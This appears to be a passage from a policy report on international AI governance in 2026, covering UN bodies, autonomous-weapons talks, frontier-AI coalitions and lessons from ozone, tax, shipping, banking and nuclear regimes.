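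The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts review evidence about AI's risks and benefits, but their reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, had no power to adopt rules. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

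The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a decision. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against and lost 117 to 2. But the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to states, so it could not have made the United States follow the panel's advice.

The Security Council, by contrast, can bind all 193 UN member states whether or not they agree. In 2004 it used this power to require every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle it could also require every state to license frontier training runs. Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom.

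Both bodies took up AI in September 2026, and the United States rejected global control of it. A year earlier, Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Council can't impose limits as long as that is American policy.

The position makes sense for a country that believes it is ahead, because a global regulator would mostly restrain American companies and would give rival governments a say in how. Washington has been more willing to talk where it keeps control of the result, as in the dialogue it agreed to hold with China that month. In September, some governments issued their own joint statement, which is also not a treaty.

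António Guterres, who has pressed for international rules on AI as UN Secretary-General, leaves office at the end of 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of his successor as critical. A Secretary-General can put AI on the agenda and embarrass reluctant governments, but cannot overrule them.

### Military AI: the A Coruña declaration

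Governments are most afraid of holding back in military AI because falling behind could mean losing a war. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to their targets. An army that insisted on a human pilot for that stretch would lose drones whenever the enemy jammed the radio link.

In February 2026 more than 80 states attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its declaration, which affirms human responsibility for the use of AI weapons and encourages careful testing and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse it, although it was voluntary and carried no penalty.

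Earlier summits had drawn broader support. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the following year, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. According to Reuters, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries.

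His description fits the behaviour of the states that refused, but it doesn't fully explain it. A voluntary declaration isn't legally binding, so endorsing one puts almost no limit on a state's military. The two powers may have refused because they expected its principles to become law later, or because they wanted to keep critics from quoting it against them. Either reason would mean that they took the declaration more seriously than its legal status suggests.

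### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiations concern lethal autonomous weapons, often called killer robots. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines these as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A drone whose operator makes every targeting decision does not qualify, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

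International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already obliges states and other parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Soldiers and commanders who deliberately break these rules can face prosecution for war crimes. It is much harder to hold someone responsible when a machine chose the target and nobody can explain why.

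For more than a decade, governments have discussed adding specific rules on autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects.

At the convention's review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to spend ten days in 2022 considering "possible measures".

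The next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, had a similar result. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for weapons that kill without human control. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pressed to adopt binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia.

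After five days of UN talks on autonomous weapons, the parties agreed on 21 November 2026 to two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. A binding protocol is one option. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to agree on a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

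This is a small advance on 2021. The experts had already agreed on the possible elements of an instrument, and they now have a mandate to write one, but no party has accepted any new restriction on its weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, called the result a missed opportunity.

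#### How one state sets the outcome

Suppose the parties could agree on rules of any strictness from 0 to 10, and each would accept anything up to its own limit. If 127 parties would accept an 8 and one would accept no more than a 2, the conference can agree on a 2 at most. That maximum stays at 2 even if the 127 become willing to accept a 10, because it depends only on the limit of the most reluctant state.

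The history of these talks fits the example. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that had called for new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons. By October 2026, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. The two counts measure slightly different things, but support clearly grew a great deal. The conference still produced more talks.

Deciding by consensus also lets a state that would rather have no rules stay silent while Russia objects, and so avoid criticism. Fewer states may therefore support rules than it appears.

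The usual defence of consensus is that a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. In the example, a majority vote would have produced an 8, but the reluctant state would have refused to ratify it. If that state has one of the world's largest armies, the others may prefer a 2 that binds everyone. This defence is convincing when the weak text contains real duties, but much less so when the parties can agree only on more talks, as in Geneva.

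The experts' recommendations will in turn need consensus, so the states that blocked binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

#### A treaty among the willing

States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021, pointing out that governments had banned antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions through independent processes. States could also use the UN General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3.

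The willing states would gain a good deal by leaving. They could ban weapons that target people, as the Red Cross recommends, without softening the text to satisfy Russia. They could forbid their own companies to make or export such weapons, and prosecute those that did. This would help against armed groups and criminals getting autonomous weapons, which the great powers also have reason to fear. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR, in remarks that Mother Jones quotes, that such groups can already buy or build some of these weapons.

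The treaty would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced systems. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* warns that UN efforts on AI could face the same problem as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A member that bordered a hostile non-member would be giving up weapons that its neighbour kept, so countries in that position might also stay out, or join and then leave when they felt threatened.

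Checking compliance would be difficult in either forum. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. The 1980 convention has no inspectors. A new treaty could create some, but only its members would have to admit them.

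On balance, supporters of binding rules would do best to keep working in Geneva while preparing to leave the talks there. The experts' text will be useful wherever states adopt it. The United States and Russia have some reason to help write it if they believe that a stricter treaty will otherwise go ahead without them, but that threat works only if enough governments are willing to carry it out.

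### Do talks prepare binding rules or replace them?

Supporters of non-binding talks see them as the first stage of lawmaking, because governments must agree on what they are regulating before they can write a treaty, and can do so more safely in discussions without legal consequences. The Council of Europe went from a feasibility study to a finished treaty in three and a half years. The treaty's definition of an AI system is very close to the one in the EU's AI Act, and both follow a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had developed for its voluntary AI principles. Similarly, companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. California might have done this anyway, because several companies had written frameworks before the summit.

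Critics answer that talks let governments look active while they do nothing. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained after the Geneva conference that states had been content to talk about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year" as the weapons spread. In 2021 the United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct. Human Rights Watch opposed voluntary measures because it thought they would clear the way for widespread use of the weapons. Once armies have bought autonomous weapons and trained with them, a ban requires them to give up much more than it would have before.

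Which side is right depends largely on what is stopping an agreement. If governments are in a stag hunt, talks can assure each of them that the others will cooperate. But talks will not change the mind of a government that expects to gain by staying free of limits, and a long mandate gives that government time to build what the others want to ban. A lack of assurance no longer seems to be the obstacle in the autonomous-weapons talks, since after fourteen years everyone knows where Russia and the United States stand.

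Talks about limits on frontier training are at a much earlier stage. Governments have barely discussed what such a limit would measure or how they would check compliance, so non-binding work could still achieve a lot. The lesson from Geneva is that states should agree at the start on what happens if consensus fails. For instance, a mandate could send the text to the General Assembly for a vote if there is no consensus after two years. Opponents could still refuse to join the treaty, but they could no longer stop other states from adopting it.

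## Which earlier international regimes held against outsiders?

When states adopt a treaty over the objections of others, those others become outsiders who can undersell the members' industries, attract businesses that the members restrict, or threaten the members until they give up. Governments have faced this problem over ozone, bank capital, corporate tax, shipping and nuclear weapons, with very different results.

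| Regime | Main outsiders | Gain from staying out | Penalty or inducement | Is compliance visible? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | At first, many developing countries | Cheap chemicals and more exports | Trade bans; money and extra time for poorer countries | Mostly | Every UN member joined |
| Basel accords (banks) | Countries that adopt late or loosely | Lower costs for their banks | Pressure from foreign regulators and investors | Yes | Wide adoption, with long delays to the latest rules |
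| Global minimum tax | The United States, among others | Lower taxes for their companies | Other countries collect the missing tax | Mostly | In force, with an exemption for US companies |
| Net-Zero Framework (shipping) | None yet; the US and Saudi Arabia lead the opposition | Cheaper fuel | Charges on ships that emit too much | Mostly | Not adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (nuclear weapons) | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea left | Nuclear weapons | Loss of nuclear trade; sanctions; protection by allies | Partly | Nine nuclear-armed states |

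### Trade bans that members rarely needed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and selling them abroad, and factories could have moved there.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules removed much of the gain from staying outside it. The current text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members as of 1 January 1990. The original version, also published by UNEP, provided for a later ban on products containing those chemicals, so an outsider risked losing sales of refrigerators too. Duncan Brack's chapter on trade and the protocol explains that a non-member could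 escape the restrictions by submitting data showing that it was complying with the treaty.

Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help these countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, so no outside countries remained to penalise.

The bans and the money arrived at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The treaty also addressed an unusually easy problem. Chemical companies could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, and the largest producer country stood to gain from acting alone. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites American estimates that a phase-out by the United States alone would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits. In Barrett's model, by contrast, a country that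 restrains itself alone always loses.

Members can check compliance through the detailed reporting duties and compulsory import and export licences described in WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The cheating took about six years to discover, but the delay did limited harm because the ozone layer recovers over decades.

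### Nordhaus's climate club

The ozone treaty restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled and products containing them. For climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a much broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

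Nordhaus tested this idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club achieved more than minimal cuts in emissions. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, and at $50 the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff could not sustain a large club, because joining becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the harm from a given tariff stays about the same.

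The tariffs in this model can also benefit the members that impose them, because tariffs raise money and lower import prices. This answers Barrett's worry that countries might not carry out a penalty that hurts them too. However, Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he recommended changing international trade law to prevent it. That assumption matters because the United States has since threatened to retaliate against both the minimum tax and the shipping rules.

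### The minimum tax and its American exemption

The OECD designed the global minimum tax so that large multinational companies pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate.

Suppose a company earns $100 million in a tax haven that charges it nothing. Under the simplest version of the rules, three kinds of government can collect the missing $15 million:

1. The haven can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
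2. If the haven doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect it.
3. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it through the "undertaxed profits rule".

The company pays the same amount whether or not the haven joins, so a haven that stays out loses the revenue and can no longer attract the company with a lower tax bill. This removes most of the reward for free riding.

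The third step could reach American companies' profits even though the United States had not adopted the tax. According to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* (2026), the US government regarded this as taxation outside a country's borders. President Trump withdrew the United States from the project in January 2025, and in May Congress proposed an extra tax on people and companies connected to countries with "unfair foreign taxes". In June the G7 group of large economies agreed to exempt American companies from the second and third steps, and Congress then dropped its proposal.

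The wider group, which has 147 member countries and jurisdictions according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, followed in January 2026. Companies can qualify for the exemption if their home country's tax system meets certain tests, but only the United States was listed as qualifying when the package came out. Milin and Georges (2026) say in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the tests precisely match existing American policy.

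American policy is more lenient because it pools a company's foreign profits. Milin and Georges give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in the first and none in the second. Under the global rules, it owes another $15 for the second country. With pooling, even at the same 15 per cent rate, it owes only another $10, because the $5 it paid above that rate in the first country counts towards the tax due for the second.

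*G7 France*, a publication for the group's 2026 summit, reports that China, Poland and the Czech Republic objected that they did not qualify for the special treatment, and that Estonia raised concerns about competitiveness. The OECD will review the arrangement by 2029 and, according to A&O Shearman, will consider whether companies have moved their headquarters to take advantage of it.

Still, much of the system remains. American companies have to pay the domestic top-up taxes that dozens of countries now charge. The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) reports that Sweden's parliament approved the American exemption on 25 November, but also that Saudi Arabia announced on 19 November that it would introduce a domestic top-up tax in 2027. *How pillar two survived political shock*, from the accountants' body ICAEW, calls the result an adaptation rather than a collapse.

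Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, was more pessimistic, arguing that most countries with large multinationals would be better off leaving, that the rules for dealing with outsiders were weak, and that the system might unravel. It hasn't so far. The undertaxed profits rule was strong enough to make the United States threaten retaliation, but the rule's supporters were not willing to risk it to keep the rule.

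### The shipping rules that governments never adopted

International shipping produces almost 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The draft combined a fuel standard that would tighten over time with a charge on ships that failed to meet it.

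Shipowners have a strong incentive to avoid such a rule. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) reports that conventional fuel in Singapore cost $22.78 per gigajoule in October, while sustainable methanol cost $48.47. But registering a ship in a country that stays out would not have been an easy way to avoid the rule, because the framework would amend an existing pollution treaty that bars members from treating non-members' ships more favourably when they visit. Countries that wanted to protect their shipowners or their oil exports therefore had good reason to stop the framework before it took effect.

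The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported a global fee on shipping emissions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). In October 2025, governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision. IMO (2025) said they would return to it in twelve months and work towards consensus in the meantime.

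The UN shipping talks that ended on 4 December 2026 never reopened the session that could have adopted the climate framework. The US, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia opposed it, according to an observer in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). Panama and Liberia run two of the world's largest ship registers. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most governments, including China and the EU's members, still backed the framework.

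Governments agreed instead on an outline for a weaker replacement. Carbon Brief reports that the outline swaps the two sets of emissions targets for a single set, which would split in two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund.

Talks on the replacement resume in April 2027, and MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) says another important meeting will follow in October. Any substantial change has to circulate for six months before adoption, so governments probably could not adopt the replacement before October. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

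The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports his concern that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that the rules need. He may be right, but waiting for unity lets a minority delay rules that a two-thirds majority could adopt under the treaty.

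Some of the shipping industry wanted the global rules. The EU and the United Kingdom already have similar ones, so European shipowners face stricter terms than their competitors. German shipowners supported the framework, cash.ch reports. Companies already bound by rules at home can help build support for a treaty. AI developers that comply with strict European rules might likewise want their rivals to face the same costs.

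American pressure won an exemption from the minimum tax but stopped the shipping framework. One likely reason is that many countries had already written the tax into their own laws and were collecting money from it, which gave them a reason to defend it. The shipping framework would have taken effect only after the IMO adopted it. Two cases support only a tentative lesson, but they favour passing AI limits in national law first and linking them internationally later.

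### Bank rules that wait for one another

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Holding more capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable. A country with loose capital rules gives its banks an advantage, but if one of them fails, the damage can spread abroad. So banking regulators have much the same problem as governments whose AI developers might cut back on safety to compete.

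The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed on its first common standard in 1988, which required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk. The committee's standards have no legal force, yet more than 100 countries eventually adopted this one.

The United States and the United Kingdom reached their own agreement on bank capital in 1987 and indicated they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets, which included the world's two most important financial centres. This gave other governments, including Japan's, a strong reason to negotiate. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), argue that American politicians mainly wanted to shift costs onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. If so, two governments with large markets created a global standard partly out of self-interest.

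United Nations University offers the Basel accords as a model for coordinating AI rules, but their recent history is less encouraging. The Basel Committee finished its latest reforms in 2017 and, during the pandemic, postponed their target start date to 2023. American regulators proposed strict rules in July 2023 but retreated after banks campaigned against them. In January 2025 the Bank of England delayed its version until 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. The EU applied most of the reforms by its own deadline but twice postponed the part on trading risks, citing international competition.

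Poor information does not explain these delays. Banking rules are public, and the committee reviews whether its members have followed the standards. In 2014 it judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" but had no power to impose a penalty. Regulators could see that others were not implementing the standards, which gave them a reason to delay too. For AI, inspections would help only if governments had already decided what to do when somebody fails one.

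### Nuclear weapons: inspections, suppliers and protection

Military advantage is a much stronger reason to stay out of a treaty than cheap fuel or low taxes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

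In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade. Nine have them today. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger.

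Many countries might never have built a bomb anyway, so the low number of nuclear states does not prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States. South Korea, for example, relied on American military protection and gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from Washington, while North Korea had much less to lose from defying the United States.

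Control of supplies helped too. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members generally refused major nuclear exports to any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. But in 2008 they exempted India, giving a powerful outsider its own terms, as had happened with the minimum tax. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India.

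Inspectors also missed serious cheating. Iraq was a member of the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme that outsiders fully uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since voluntarily accepted wider inspections. Inspections have not ended the use of force either. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, also a treaty member, and Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors.

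### How does AI compare?

As in the ozone and nuclear cases, AI has few producers, both of frontier models and of the chips that train them, so supplier controls are one of the more promising methods to copy. The obstacle is that the United States, which hosts most frontier AI developers, rejects global governance of AI. By contrast, it wanted to phase out CFCs when it was their largest producer, and it later led efforts to restrict nuclear exports.

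The American exemption from the minimum tax is therefore also only partly reassuring. The tax can still do a good deal without full American participation, because other countries continue to tax American companies' profits within their borders. An AI treaty that limited release could also work this way, but one that limited training and exempted American companies would leave out much of the world's frontier development.

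The gains from breaking an AI agreement could also be far larger and arrive sooner. If a country's exports to club members are worth 10 per cent of its national income, a 5 per cent tariff would, in simple theory, cost it at most about 0.5 per cent of that income. If the country expected unrestricted AI development to raise its income by 2 per cent, the tariff would have to be at least 20 per cent to outweigh that gain. If it expected lasting military dominance, probably no tariff in Nordhaus's range would be enough.

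Slow procedures are also a bigger problem for limits on AI. A change to the shipping rules has to circulate for six months. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, the length of task that AI models can complete would nearly triple in that time. A cheater that stayed hidden for six years, as CFC producers apparently did, could develop many generations of models.

AI is also harder to observe, because a forbidden training run leaves nothing in the air for scientists to measure. Just Security notes that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and doubts that the same will be true of AI weapons. Large data centres are easier to find, so for now the nuclear comparison works better for training AI than for using it.

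Whether customers have substitutes depends on what an AI agreement forbids. If it required developers to test a model and secure it against theft, customers could use the tested model instead, perhaps a few months later, which would be a fairly close substitute, as the replacements for CFCs were. If it stopped all training above a certain scale, developers could offer smaller or specialised models, but those might not do what the forbidden ones could. The ozone treaty therefore gives more support to a common minimum for testing and security than to a long halt. Nordhaus's results also favour the less demanding agreement, because a modest penalty sustained a large club only when members did not have to do too much.

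The biggest difference between AI and the subjects of the ozone, tax, banking and shipping regimes is AI's military value. Nuclear technology has military value too, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Fuel for most power reactors is below 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. No similar measurement separates a civilian frontier model from a military one. An ally's protection can also partly replace a nuclear weapon, as it did for South Korea, but the United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them.

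The nuclear treaty was also easier for the great powers to accept because it let them keep their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of its text together during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. This is good evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate to restrict others. Limits on frontier AI would be harder for the United States and China to accept, since they would have to restrict themselves.

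## Could a coalition hold without the United States and China?

In September 2026 a group of smaller powers began to work together on frontier AI without waiting for the United States or China. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The Dutch government published it the next day.

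### The governments that have come forward

News reports put the number of countries behind the call at 20, 21 or 22. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 signatories. Stubb and his prime minister both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

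The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

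The word "mandatory" is misleading here, because the leaders address that request to companies and don't promise to pass any law. The call creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and it doesn't ask for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the main absentees as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

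France held its own meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories, of which all but France had already signed in September. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part but are not on that list, and the US Treasury secretary also attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

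The Paris text is more detailed than the September one. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, using a standard format. The repository would be particularly useful to countries like Kenya or Iceland, which are unlikely to test frontier models themselves. ABC Color reports that governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

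The two official English versions differ slightly. The Canadian one lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. The difference may be only a drafting slip, but verification is the hardest of the four to agree on.

#### Canada's board and Britain's presidency

Canada wants a permanent AI safety body. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested one like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed this "technology stability board" with other G7 governments on 22 September and said it would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

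The Financial Stability Board is an odd template for that job, because it does not examine individual banks. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, recommends policies to them and reviews whether they have followed through. It has no legal power over them. A board that tested AI models would need technical staff, secure computers and access to unreleased systems. Even then, its verdict would matter only if governments had promised to bar models that failed from their markets.

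By 3 December, Solomon was calling the board urgent but would not say whether governments had agreed to create it (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). Canada has not clearly claimed the leading role either. When reporters raised the question in September, Solomon talked mainly about domestic legislation and Canada's $150 million investment in safety work by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

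The European Commission has offered to work with Canada and others on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security. EU leaders want a global pact, but in December they were still only calling for one. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Støre hopes that the G7 and the G20, the larger group of major economies, will take up the cause. The timing is awkward because the United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027.

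Britain leads the G20 in the same year, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that in November he intended to put AI at the forefront of the discussions. As of December, negotiations had not begun. The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so Britain can use it to bring them into an agreement but not to go ahead without them.

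### Certifying countries

None of these initiatives makes it costly to stay out. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to do that in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their scheme, called jurisdictional certification, has five steps:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation examines whether each jurisdiction's laws and regulators make developers meet the standards. It leaves the inspection of companies to national regulators.
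3. It certifies the jurisdictions that pass.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
5. Members can also stop exporting specialised inputs, such as AI chips, to those jurisdictions.

The organisation could make both trade bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with outsiders would become an outsider itself.

The scheme borrows from existing bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It can't fine anyone, but banks become wary of business with a listed country. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income. Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, which all signed the September call, have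 each spent time on the list since 2021 and tightened their rules to get off it.

That is good evidence that certification can change how middle-sized countries behave, but much weaker evidence that a coalition could hold without the superpowers. The G7, including the United States, founded the task force, and a bank that loses access to dollars is in serious trouble. No AI coalition could make a comparable threat without American help.

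AI is also harder to stop at a border than money. Suppose an engineer in Ohio uses an uncertified model to help design a pump. Read strictly, the fourth step would keep the pump out of Rotterdam, but no customs officer could tell how the engineer had designed it. A coalition that seriously tried to enforce this would end up banning much of what America exports. A workable version would cover AI services and perhaps a short list of products that run on them.

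#### What to do about American developers

Under the scheme, the coalition would presumably have to refuse certification to the United States, even though many businesses in member countries use American models. Members could soften this by letting a developer from an uncertified country apply on its own if it opened its testing to a member's regulator. The EU's AI Act already works roughly like this, because it binds any company that sells in Europe. The exception would keep American models available but remove most of the pressure on Washington to regulate.

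Another possibility is to certify California. Trager and colleagues had countries in mind, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and California has a frontier AI law. American states can't conclude treaties, but a foreign organisation could recognise a state's rules without a treaty. Climate policy offers a partial precedent. California and Quebec linked their carbon markets in 2014, and the federal government sued to break the link but lost in a district court in 2020. California's SB 53 would probably fall short of any serious standard, since it mostly requires reporting, and Congress could still override it. The stronger law described in the state's November recommendations would have a better chance.

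### What the coalition's market is worth to a developer

The threat of a sales ban deters a developer only to the extent that it values the sales it would lose. The best measure of this would be the share of each developer's revenue that comes from coalition members, and the members' share of world output is a rough substitute. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, the 20 signatories and the rest of the EU produce about a quarter of world output, or about 30 per cent excluding China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would raise that 30 per cent to about 40 per cent.

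These figures are probably too high as estimates of revenue, since American businesses have been especially heavy buyers of AI. Only eight of the EU's 27 governments signed, but the figures include the whole EU because a rule on market access would be EU law.

Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit, a quarter of it from customers in the coalition. It should accept any condition that costs less than $2.5 billion. More thorough testing, better protection against theft and prompt incident reports might cost a few hundred million. But if the developer promised to stop training more capable models and customers elsewhere moved to a rival that made no such promise, it could lose most of its $10 billion, so it would sooner give up the coalition's customers.

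The coalition's market therefore seems large enough to secure safety duties but much too small to secure a halt to development. Britain, Japan and South Korea would add to its leverage but wouldn't change this conclusion.

### Who controls the chips?

Unlike a sales ban, control over chips could stop a developer from training a model. The table shows who holds some of the most important parts of the supply chain. The last column refers to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains.

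| What frontier AI needs | Main holder | Signed the September call? | In Pax Silica? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands (ASML) | Yes | Yes |
| Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Germany (Zeiss, Trumpf) | Yes | Yes |
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia and others) | No | Yes, as leader |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | Taiwan (TSMC) | No | Yes |
| High-speed memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | No | Yes |
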